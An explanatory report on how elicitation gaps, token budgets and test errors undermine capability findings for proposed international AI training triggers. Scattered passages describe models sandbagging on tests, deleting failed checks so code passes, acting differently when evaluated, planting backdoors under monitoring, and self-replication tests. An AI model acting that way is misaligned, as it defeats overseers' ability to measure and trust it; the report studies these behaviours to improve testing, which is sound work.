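# Elicitation gaps as a source of doubt in international findings of AI capability

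## How a capability trigger would be tested, and why a test can read low

An elicitation gap is the difference between what a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model measures and what the model could do if people used it more effectively. The same model can fail a task with one attempt and only a text box, then complete it with a web browser, a way to keep notes and a day of computing time. The gap becomes a diplomatic problem once states attach consequences to test results. One of the heaviest that researchers and campaigners have proposed is a halt to training, the costly process of adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well.

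A training trigger is a capability level that states write into an agreement in advance. Once a model reaches it, they must halt the kinds of training that the agreement names. A capability finding is an authorised body's formal conclusion that the trigger has been "met" or "not met". The submitting party, which is the developer whose model is under test together with the state responsible for that developer, will usually want a finding of "not met".

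### From the trigger to the finding

Suppose a treaty requires training to halt once a model can succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

The negotiators have already chosen a dangerous capability, in this case breaking into computer systems. Test designers then build the tasks. They might write a hundred break-ins on simulated networks, pay experienced security testers to attempt them, and keep the fifty that take about eight hours. Next, testers run the model on every task, preferably several times because its output varies between runs, and compare the share of tasks it completes with the 80% in the treaty. Finally, the authorised body issues its finding, and if that finding is "met", the parties stop training.

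No body holds that authority today. The nearest candidate is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was formed in November 2024 and was previously called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member. The Network develops shared methods but cannot make findings that bind a state. Even its guidance for outside testers, *Best Practice*, does not cover the interpretation of results, which a capability finding requires.

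### Where a low score comes from

Most of the difficulty comes from running the model, because testers make many choices about how to do it. Six terms describe these choices.

- Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to perform as well as it can on a test. A tester who rewrites a confusing instruction and sees the score rise is doing elicitation.
- A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools, manage memory and act over many steps. One example is a program that passes the model's commands to a real computer, returns the output and keeps a list of the passwords found so far.
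- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a limited set of examples or tasks, such as a few thousand worked solutions to hacking puzzles.
- Post-training is all the training that follows the initial large run. It includes fine-tuning and also reinforcement learning, as when a developer rewards a model each time its code passes a set of checks.
- A token budget is the amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that a model may read and produce in one attempt. A model with a budget of one million tokens that has spent 900,000 on reading a program has little left for attacking it.
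- A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours completes three-hour tasks four times in five.

The imagined treaty halts training when a model reaches an 80% time horizon of eight hours on cyber tasks. The best-known time horizons come from METR, a non-profit that gives AI agents software tasks and records how long each would take a human expert. METR's headline figures use a 50% success rate. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, reports that in May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, but warned that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. That figure can't be compared directly with the treaty's threshold, because the tasks differ and any model's horizon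 is shorter at 80% than at 50%.

Suppose that a model completes 33 of the fifty treaty tasks, or 66%. Fifty is a small sample, so the testers calculate a 95% confidence interval, 0.66 ± 1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 50), which runs from about 53% to 79%. The whole interval is below the trigger, so a finding of "not met" seems well supported. Then another team gives the same model a better scaffold, and it completes 41 of the fifty tasks, or 82%. The interval didn't account for a change of scaffold because it covers only how the score would vary over other tasks of the same kind, run in the same way. If the treaty counts the better scaffold as a relevant means, the elicitation gap was 16 percentage points. Running another thousand tasks under the first scaffold would have narrowed the interval without reducing the gap.

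A test can also read low for reasons other than the scaffold. A developer's safeguards may make the model refuse to attack anything, so it scores near zero on a hacking test regardless of its skill. The company hosting the model may serve it in a compressed or misconfigured form. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns testers of both problems, and also warns that a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests it is being evaluated. Developers acknowledge that tests can understate a model's capability. Bello notes that OpenAI calls its own evaluations "a lower bound".

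Two competent teams can also reach opposite conclusions about the same models. Bello describes how researchers at Fudan University in China concluded in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a red line by copying themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. Different scaffolds or different definitions of self-replication could explain the disagreement. Under a treaty, the first result would have meant a halt, while the second would have allowed work to continue.

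Tests can also overstate a model's capability. A model may find a solution file left in the test environment, or look up the answers online, and so score well on work it cannot do. Testers can also inflate a score by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they later report. A false trigger is a finding that a model meets the trigger when it lacks the capability, and it stops training unnecessarily. Weak elicitation makes a missed trigger more likely, in which the body finds "not met" and training continues on a model that already has the capability.

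### What states have agreed so far

No international training trigger based on capability is in force at the end of 2026, though states have discussed shared thresholds for more than two years. The first large pledge came in May 2024, when the UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that countries would work together to "set thresholds where risks become severe" (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*).

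The wording had become little more specific by September 2026. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, a group of leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They named no threshold and no way to measure one, and convening states is a much weaker response than halting training. Bello concludes that a threshold cannot trigger collective action if states have neither defined it together nor learned that a model has crossed it.

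Two months later, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl. The developers that signed promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training", which would provide the physical means of carrying out a halt. The signatories also committed to a common evaluation framework and recognised a role for the Network in making results comparable. They did not set a capability level at which anyone must use the shutdown mechanisms. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

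Those two governments have separately made two narrower agreements with each other, neither of which covers AI training. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that their presidents agreed in November that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but that neither side has explained how this will work.

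The capability triggers now in operation are voluntary and set by companies. Many developers have published "if-then commitments", promises to take specific precautions when a model reaches a capability threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. This is the elicitation gap in practice, since the companies had results below the threshold but did not trust them to settle whether the models had reached it.

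A company can also change its own threshold. According to Bello, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that a new model met the wording of its threshold for chemical and biological weapons "under a very literal reading". The company said the model fell short of the risk the threshold was meant to capture, and it rewrote the threshold in May. An international trigger would at least prevent a single developer from doing this, but negotiators would have to write wording that captures the intended risk even when read literally.

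### Proposals for a halt

*Coordinated Pausing*, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in 2023, is the proposal closest to a pure capability trigger. Developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. Each time a model "fails" a set of evaluations, meaning that it shows a dangerous capability, its developer pauses certain research and development. (Other writers use "fail" to mean that a model could not do the task.) Other developers learn of the result and pause related work as well. The scheme binds developers, not states. The decision to pause depends entirely on the evaluation result, so a dangerous capability that the evaluation misses does not trigger a pause.

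*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty between states under which any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power must undergo audits at intervals during its development. Public AI safety institutes would carry out some of these evaluations with better access than most outside testers get. They could examine the model's inner workings and, with the fullest access, fine-tune it. If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must ensure that its development pauses. But the treaty text doesn't specify what level of capability is unacceptable, or how hard the institutes must try to draw out a model's abilities before they are satisfied. The paper's review describes evaluation as an immature science in which a change of prompt can significantly alter a score.

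The campaign group PauseAI wants an international agency to approve large training runs, and would allow systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, only if somebody can guarantee their safety. It counts a system as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), uses more than 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or has "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4". The last criterion is a forecast about a model that does not yet exist, so no test could settle it in advance. PauseAI accepts that capabilities are hard to predict and that this part of the threshold may be hard to enforce, as Scholefield and colleagues point out.

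The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), makes the milder request that governments register models and training runs above "certain compute or capability thresholds". It gives no method for measuring capability.

These difficulties help explain why most drafters prefer to count computing operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a little under what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise assumes a cap on training compute. An inspector can count operations without having to elicit a model's full capability, so the elicitation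 gap does not affect the measurement. But compute is only a loose proxy for capability, and it becomes looser as algorithms improve. The 2025 draft sets its limit low partly as a buffer against such progress. It also sets a separate cap of 10²³ operations on post-training for models that predate the agreement.

### Two questions for a capability treaty

States that choose a capability trigger anyway will have to settle two matters that these proposals leave largely open. The first is whether a finding should allow for what the test missed. The authorised body would make this allowance by adding an elicitation margin to the measured score or subtracting it from the trigger level. In the imagined treaty, a margin of 15 points would raise the score from 66% to 81% and stop training. The decision would then rest on tasks that no tester has seen the model complete.

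A capability test also raises the question of who must show that it missed little. Opinion is already divided on a related question, who must prove that a model is dangerous or safe. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety" but admit that the ideal form of such evidence is out of reach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the international debate on red lines leans towards putting the burden on developers, who would have to demonstrate before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability.

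The two answers together shape the submitting party's incentives. That party gains from a half-hearted test if the treaty has no margin and leaves the burden of proof to others. A large margin that shrinks with evidence of thorough elicitation gives it a reason to try hard.

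## Which capability a trigger refers to: shown, reachable now or reachable later

States need to agree on what "the model can do X" means before they can settle the size of a margin or who has to justify it. The claim is usually easy to judge when the model succeeds in a test, for example when testers have watched it break into a network. It is much harder to judge after a failure, because someone with more money, a better scaffold or another year of research might have succeeded with the same model. Negotiators have to decide which of these advantages to allow for when judging what the model can do.

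### A gap needs an actor, a budget and a date

Let C(m, e) be the performance of model m under elicitation method e. In the imagined treaty, C is the share of eight-hour cyber tasks that the model would complete in a very long series. The method e includes everything the tester chooses, such as the prompt, the scaffold, any fine-tuning, the token budget and the number of attempts.

Testers try several methods and report the best result. The trigger concerns the best result over all the methods that the agreement counts, and the elicitation gap is the difference:

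gap = [highest C(m, e) among the methods the agreement counts] − [highest C(m, e) among the methods the testers tried]

The testers' logs show which methods they tried. The methods that count under the agreement depend on who is assumed to be using the model, how much that user can spend, and by what date. If negotiators leave any of these open, the size of the gap is undefined. The invented figures below all concern the model that scored 66% in the treaty's test, with the trigger set at 80%.

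| Methods the agreement counts | Best performance | Gap | Trigger reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those the testers tried | 66% | 0 points | No |
| A hobbyist's, at $100 per task, today | 70% | 4 points | No |
| A ten-person professional team's, at $10,000 per task, today | 82% | 16 points | Yes |
| A state agency's, at $1 million per task, today | 88% | 22 points | Yes |
| The ten-person team's, a year from now | 92% | 26 points | Yes |

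A delegation that wants a halt and a delegation that opposes one could each quote a correct figure from this table.

Counting more methods can only raise the best reachable performance, so naming a richer actor or a later date never shrinks the gap between shown and reachable capability. But the gap can be negative if the testers had means that the named actor lacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives hacking results for three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. If an agreement named an ordinary customer as the actor, those scores might well exceed what that customer could achieve. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, see such a surplus as useful. An evaluator who can fine-tune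 a model, or use a version without safety training, has an advantage over attackers, but loses it if somebody steals the model's weights (its internal numbers).

### Three meanings of "can"

Existing thresholds can leave open which of these capabilities they refer to. OpenAI gives a model its top cybersecurity rating, "Critical", if the model can, for example, devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. The definition includes no budget or date. After preliminary tests of a forthcoming model called Astra, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. A treaty body allowed to find only "met" or "not met" could not record that result.

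The narrowest trigger covers only what a model has shown. Success at a task is very strong evidence of the capability, and Barnett and Thiergart consider it conclusive. Experts from other states can check the logs, and the developer cannot complain that its training was stopped because of a guess. But this trigger makes the elicitation gap zero by definition, however little effort the testers made. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the AI Security Institute built as its hardest hacking test. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the Institute noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. That possibility would not count under a trigger limited to what testers have seen.

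A trigger could instead cover what a named actor could reach today. This is closer to the harm that people fear, and it gives testers the standard of doing at least as well as that actor would. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares the labour and skills of testers and attackers. A red team (testers who play the attackers) of 100 full-time contractors, for example, would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. Both sides can use a better scaffold once somebody publishes it.

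The comparison is much less reassuring when the actor is an intelligence agency. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators may not match a state's resources, and that what a state could do is classified. The governments best able to describe what a well-funded attacker could do would be revealing their own capabilities to rivals.

Negotiators may also name the wrong actor when they specify who could reach a capability. A halt to training will often have to come before release, when the public has no access to the model. The relevant actors at that stage are the developer's own staff, its government, and anyone able to steal the weights. Experts cited by Barnett and Thiergart in 2024 thought determined states could already steal them.

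The broadest option covers capabilities that somebody could reach within a stated period, such as a year. The best argument for it is that nobody can recall published or stolen weights when a better scaffold appears. Redwood Research doubts that any developer can assemble a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community", and suggests either forecasting the improvements or rerunning the tests as methods advance. Retesting works as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers.

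A trigger based on capability reachable later is weak because it relies on forecasting. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot reliably predict future capabilities, and that one improvement in elicitation could produce a warning sign and the dangerous capability at the same time. Such a trigger would also make a developer halt training over something that nobody had yet done with the model. If the forecast period were long enough, almost any capable model might meet the trigger.

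For a model that its developer holds securely, "reachable now" combined with scheduled retesting seems the best of these options, because it does not reward weak tests or require anyone to predict research. With illustrative numbers, a clause might read: "A model meets the trigger if ten professional security engineers, with full access to it and $10,000 of computing per task, could within 60 days bring it to 80% using methods that exist on the date of the finding." One demonstration within those limits would be enough for "met", but a finding of "not met" would still be a claim about methods that nobody had tried.

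### What a user could get, and what a model might do unprompted

The actors in that clause are people, but a model acting on its own might also do damage that nobody asked for. Redwood Research treats this as a separate problem. Human-bounding elicitation aims to set an upper bound on what a human adversary could get from a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it, while generalization-bounding elicitation aims to do the same for what the model itself might do if something in real use brings out dangerous behaviour that testing did not.

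Testers use much the same techniques for human attackers and untrusted models. They represent a human attacker with a red team that is at least as capable, but to represent an untrusted model they need a version of it that behaves at least as badly as the real one plausibly might. Redwood Research gives the example of a company worried that a model might plant backdoors (hidden flaws that let an intruder in later) in its software. Researchers write programming problems, and a red team prompts the model to plant backdoors in its solutions while other software monitors it. The researchers then use the results to estimate conservatively how many backdoors the model might plant over a whole deployment.

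A budget and a list of published methods are of little use in judging this second kind of risk, because the model may choose a strategy that no human would. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training a model to copy human demonstrations could therefore make it look less able than it is. A model might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In one of the essay's examples, a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, which include collusion between AI systems. If the model sandbags only on collusion, the training never corrects this, and the low score is no evidence that the model can't collude.

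The two sources disagree about how much testing can achieve. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question" and sets out what a developer would have to show. Barnett and Thiergart think that no current method can establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, and that this matters most for autonomous systems, which might use abilities that testers never found. The sources are closer on human misuse, because Barnett and Thiergart accept that sufficiently strong evaluators could assess it in principle. The clause about ten engineers is therefore defensible for a misuse trigger. States worried about loss of control would need different wording, and perhaps a different kind of trigger.

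### Errors that better elicitation would leave in place

Several other faults can put a capability finding in doubt, and a better scaffold would cure none of them.

Sampling error is the most familiar source of doubt. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could complete nearly all of METR's tasks, and few of them were very long. Testing the model on more long tasks would narrow the interval.

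A test may also measure the wrong thing. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that many of METR's tasks are unrealistic, citing METR's own list of five systematic differences from real work, including that a program scores every task. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that models did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. Better elicitation on tidy tasks would raise the score without showing how well the model handles a badly documented network. The same paper found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, so a headline figure of 17 hours might correspond to three or four hours on the treaty's terms.

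The treaty's "eight hours" refers to how long people take to do a task, so applying it requires timing people. METR averages the times of the successful human attempts at each task, leaving out people who tried and failed. It treats that average as exact, even when it rests on very few attempts, and uses rough estimates for tasks that no human completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis in November without assuming that the averages are exact.

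Random uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, but systematic error would matter far more. If the recorded times were all too long or too short by about as much as one person's time differs from another's, every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

If those figures apply to a model with a measured 80% horizon of six hours, below the treaty's trigger of eight, the systematic error could put its true horizon anywhere from 2.6 to 13.8 hours. Counting failed human attempts would by itself raise the measured horizon to between 7.7 and 8.8 hours, which could cross the trigger without any change to the model or its scaffold.

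ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. That supports forecasts of progress, but a trigger depends on the level that one model has reached. At the doubling time of about seven months in METR's original paper, a factor of 2.3 amounts to more than eight months of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could affect the doubling time too.

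Individual entries can be wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, written by someone who supplied a task to one of METR's collections, reports that the task's easy version was listed at 18 hours and its hard version at 10. Hours are also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier for a model than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

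Statistical analysis can add further error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a modelling mistake whose correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A treaty body using the uncorrected estimates could have found that a model met the trigger, then discovered the next month that it had been below the threshold.

### Scores that are too high

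Some errors offset the elicitation gap by making a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model scores 66%, but ten of those points come from memorised answers, so its real performance under the tested scaffold is 56%. If a better scaffold would raise its real performance to 72%, the elicitation gap is 16 points. The reported score is only six points below what is reachable, because the two errors largely cancel. Correcting only one of them would move the reported score further from 72%.

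Memorised answers can inflate a test result when a developer trains a model, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models in 2025 were in the range of one to four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks, and that the topic of each task was public. A laboratory could have improved its result by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that the upward trend rests on six years of results and on other datasets. That is a fair defence of the trend, but it does not help a body that has to rule on a single model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private.

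Models also cheat. The Network's examples include disabling or deleting the checks a program has failed, so that broken code passes. Testers can often catch this by reading the transcripts, and the Network suggests scanning them with software when there are too many to read.

Searching for the best method can inflate a score even if everyone is honest. Twenty scaffolds might all bring a model to exactly 66% in the long run, but on fifty tasks each measured score would have a standard error of about 6.7 points. If these errors were independent, the best of the twenty would typically score about 78%, close to the treaty's trigger, with no real improvement. The effect would be smaller if the scaffolds were tested on the same tasks. The Network's remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and report results from another, which is typically 20% to 30% of the total. With fifty tasks, that leaves at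 most 15 for reporting, and the 95% interval around 66% widens from about 13 points either side to about 24. The remedy therefore increases sampling error unless more tasks are added.

A mistake in the test environment can make the task easier, as happened with Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. Experts reviewed its security, and the designers planted no route in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. But Thesis9 reports that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the Institute intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an intruder with an existing foothold would, and no defenders were watching.

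Whether the result overstates the models' capability depends on the trigger. If the trigger is "can compromise a hardened network from a foothold inside it", the result is very strong evidence that the models meet it. If the trigger is "can break in from outside", the perfect record does not settle the question, because the models were given an easier task. The Institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. The result may also understate what the models can do. The Institute describes it as "a floor, not a ceiling", and the models did not have internet access, which might have improved their performance. The Institute still judged that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating.

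### Hard cases for the definition

The clause about ten engineers sets a limit of $10,000, so it excludes a model that can complete the treaty's tasks only at a cost of a million dollars each. That seems right for work that a skilled person finishes in a day. Barnett and Thiergart observe that a well-resourced attacker may find it easier to pursue a goal directly than to invest in eliciting a capability from a model. But a state might pay a million dollars for something that no human can do. The budget should therefore depend on what the capability is worth to the actor, and one figure will not suit every trigger. Costs also fall, as shown by the median cost of a successful run on Zero Energy, which was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

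A capability that needs a tool nobody has built yet is harder to classify. The clause counts "methods that exist on the date of the finding", which could exclude a simple program that the ten engineers would write in a week. A better clause would count any tool they could build from known techniques within the 60 days, but not tools that require a new invention. The distinction matters less for models that build their own tools, as the Institute found both Astra models did while attacking Zero Energy. If a model writes the missing tool during the test, within the permitted budget, it has shown the capability.

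Fine-tuning is the most awkward case, because it may teach a skill that the model did not have. Redwood Research suggests that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever the date "2024" appeared in its prompt. Success after such training is very little evidence of what GPT-2 could do before. Testers can reduce the problem by training on examples that differ from the test, but then a model that sandbags may do so only on the test. They could also give an older, weaker model the same training. If that model acquires the skill too, the examples probably taught the skill.

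For a misuse trigger, it makes little difference whether fine-tuning teaches a model a capability or reveals one it already had, because an attacker who can fine-tune a model to hack competently gains that capability either way. The trigger should depend more on whether the named actor has the examples, computing power and access to the weights that fine-tuning requires. But the agreement needs some limit on the amount of training, since with enough of it almost any model could reach almost any trigger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's cap on post-training for older models is one such limit, and a capability trigger could use a much lower one. Fine-tuning below the limit would count as a method e applied to the same model m. Fine-tuning above it would produce a new model, which the authorised body would have to test separately.

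## How much the computing budget changes the result

The clause about ten engineers allowed them $10,000 of computing per task. The amount matters because a model that fails with a small token budget may succeed with a larger one, even if the testers change nothing else.

### Why extra tokens help

A model attacking a simulated network uses tokens for every command it types, every file it reads and all its reasoning in between. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took 289 software and hacking tasks and compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run of each with the time a skilled person would need. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model's time horizon depends on those tasks.

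Extra tokens also let a model recover from mistakes. If a stolen password doesn't work, the model can read the error message and look for another account. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so it relies on the scaffold to keep working like this for long. Many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary written by the model.

A tester can also use tokens on repeated attempts. If a model has probability p of completing a task in one attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and ten attempts, that is 97%. But the formula applies to each task separately, not to an average across tasks. A model that always completes 15 of the fifty treaty tasks and never completes the other 35 also averages 30%, and its score will stay at 30% however many attempts it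 makes.

### One long attempt or many short ones

Testers can put a whole computing budget into one attempt or divide it among several, but dividing it doesn't help if each attempt is too short to finish the task. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all have failed, despite using more than three times as many tokens in total as one attempt of 30 million.

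A single attempt can also run too long. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, ran four AI agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems and rated their best solutions with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. They proved that independent attempts gain 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The agents gained faster than that at first, then more slowly. On a shape-packing puzzle, three attempts of about 33 million tokens each beat one of 100 million by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten attempts of 10 million by 355 points. The researchers suggest that an agent may commit early to one approach and find it increasingly hard to abandon.

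Starting afresh can also make better use of a computing budget. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) points out that each step takes more compute as an agent's record grows, so several independent attempts can be more likely to succeed than one long run on the same budget.

The imagined treaty requires a model to succeed "80% of the time", which leaves unclear whether a set of ten tries counts as a success if only one of them works. For hacking it probably should, because an intruder needs only one successful break-in and can tell when an attempt has worked. The case is weaker if failed attempts would alert the defenders.

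### What larger budgets add on different tests

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The main experiment used five benchmarks and six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the software showed the model whether each answer it submitted was correct, and in the other it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. The paper also includes AISI's existing results on two sets of hacking tasks.

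All the models used the same simple scaffold, with compaction, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The token budgets were often far above those in published tests. The table gives the average gain across models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
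| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains have different explanations. On HealthBench, models hardly improved with more than 600 times the usual budget, which suggests that extra tokens helped little with this scaffold. Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro already allow up to about 16 million tokens, so their results already included most of the benefit. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. A treaty body that capped software tests at 1 million tokens would miss that improvement. TerminalBench's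 gain looks small partly because the budget rose by only 37%. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points.

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from 12 tasks, the gain varied widely between models, and newer models may have trained on some of the published problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain depended heavily on feedback. It was 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether they were right and 8.3 when they didn't. Both figures count an attempt as successful if any submitted answer was correct, which favors a model that submits the right answer and then submits a different one. McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

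Feedback of this kind is realistic for hacking or programming, where the user can check whether something works. An attacker asking for help with an unfamiliar laboratory procedure may be unable to do this, so a treaty on biological weapons might need a different testing rule.

The best way to divide a budget also varied by benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting 5 million tokens among ten attempts raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, splitting 10 million tokens the same way raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models did worse. Newer models gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks. A treaty that fixed the number of attempts based on older models could therefore lead to underestimates of newer models' capabilities.

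### Checking whether the score is still rising

A capability curve plots measured performance against token budget. Testers can draw one from a single set of long attempts by recording how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. If three of five attempts succeed, at 1 million, 4 million and 30 million tokens, the curve rises to 20%, 40% and 60% at those budgets.

METR (2026) cautions that a long run can show how a model would perform on a smaller budget only if the model doesn't plan around its limit. A model told it had only 1 million tokens might skip the careful reading and go straight for the most likely weakness. Although METR also notes that one score at one budget is good enough if performance levels off early, it is hard to tell whether it has.

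McFadyen and colleagues check this by comparing the score at the largest budget, the cap, with the score at half that budget:

growth at the cap = [score at the cap − score at half the cap] / log₁₀ 2

The researchers measure growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens and treat anything below one point as a plateau. Suppose the model in the treaty test scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 66% at the cap of 50 million. Its growth at the cap is 6 / log₁₀(2), or about 20 points, so the test stopped too early to show the model's limit.

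By this measure, all ten models tested on the narrow hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while the newer ones were generally still improving.

The one-point limit is strict for a small test. With fifty tasks and five attempts at each, a single success in the second half of the budget adds 0.4 points to the score and gives a growth rate of 1.3, which is above the limit. One lucky attempt could therefore change the finding from "levelled off" to "still rising". A treaty body would need more attempts, or an uncertainty range around the growth rate.

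A plateau can also result from the test's rules. The scaffold ended an attempt when another model judged that three consecutive answers were essentially the same. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, this rule ended 92% to 100% of the unsuccessful attempts, most of them long before the tokens ran out. A larger budget would not have helped those attempts, but a scaffold that pushed the model towards a new approach might have.

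### Hacking tests at larger budgets

The imagined treaty concerns hacking, where the evidence that larger budgets improve results is strongest. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran on models from November 2025 and earlier. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

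In AISI's tests, each doubling of the computing budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or a little more than five points per doubling.

AISI allows models only 2.5 million tokens per task in its main series of cyber time horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the low cap keeps models comparable over time and ensures that the best models still fail some tasks. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. This is a reasonable way to track progress, but AISI says that the cap understates what models can do. A treaty body that relied on the published horizons would therefore underestimate the models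 too.

Later work by AISI found that the 80% time horizon of frontier models was roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so a correction based on last year's models would probably be too small for this year's.

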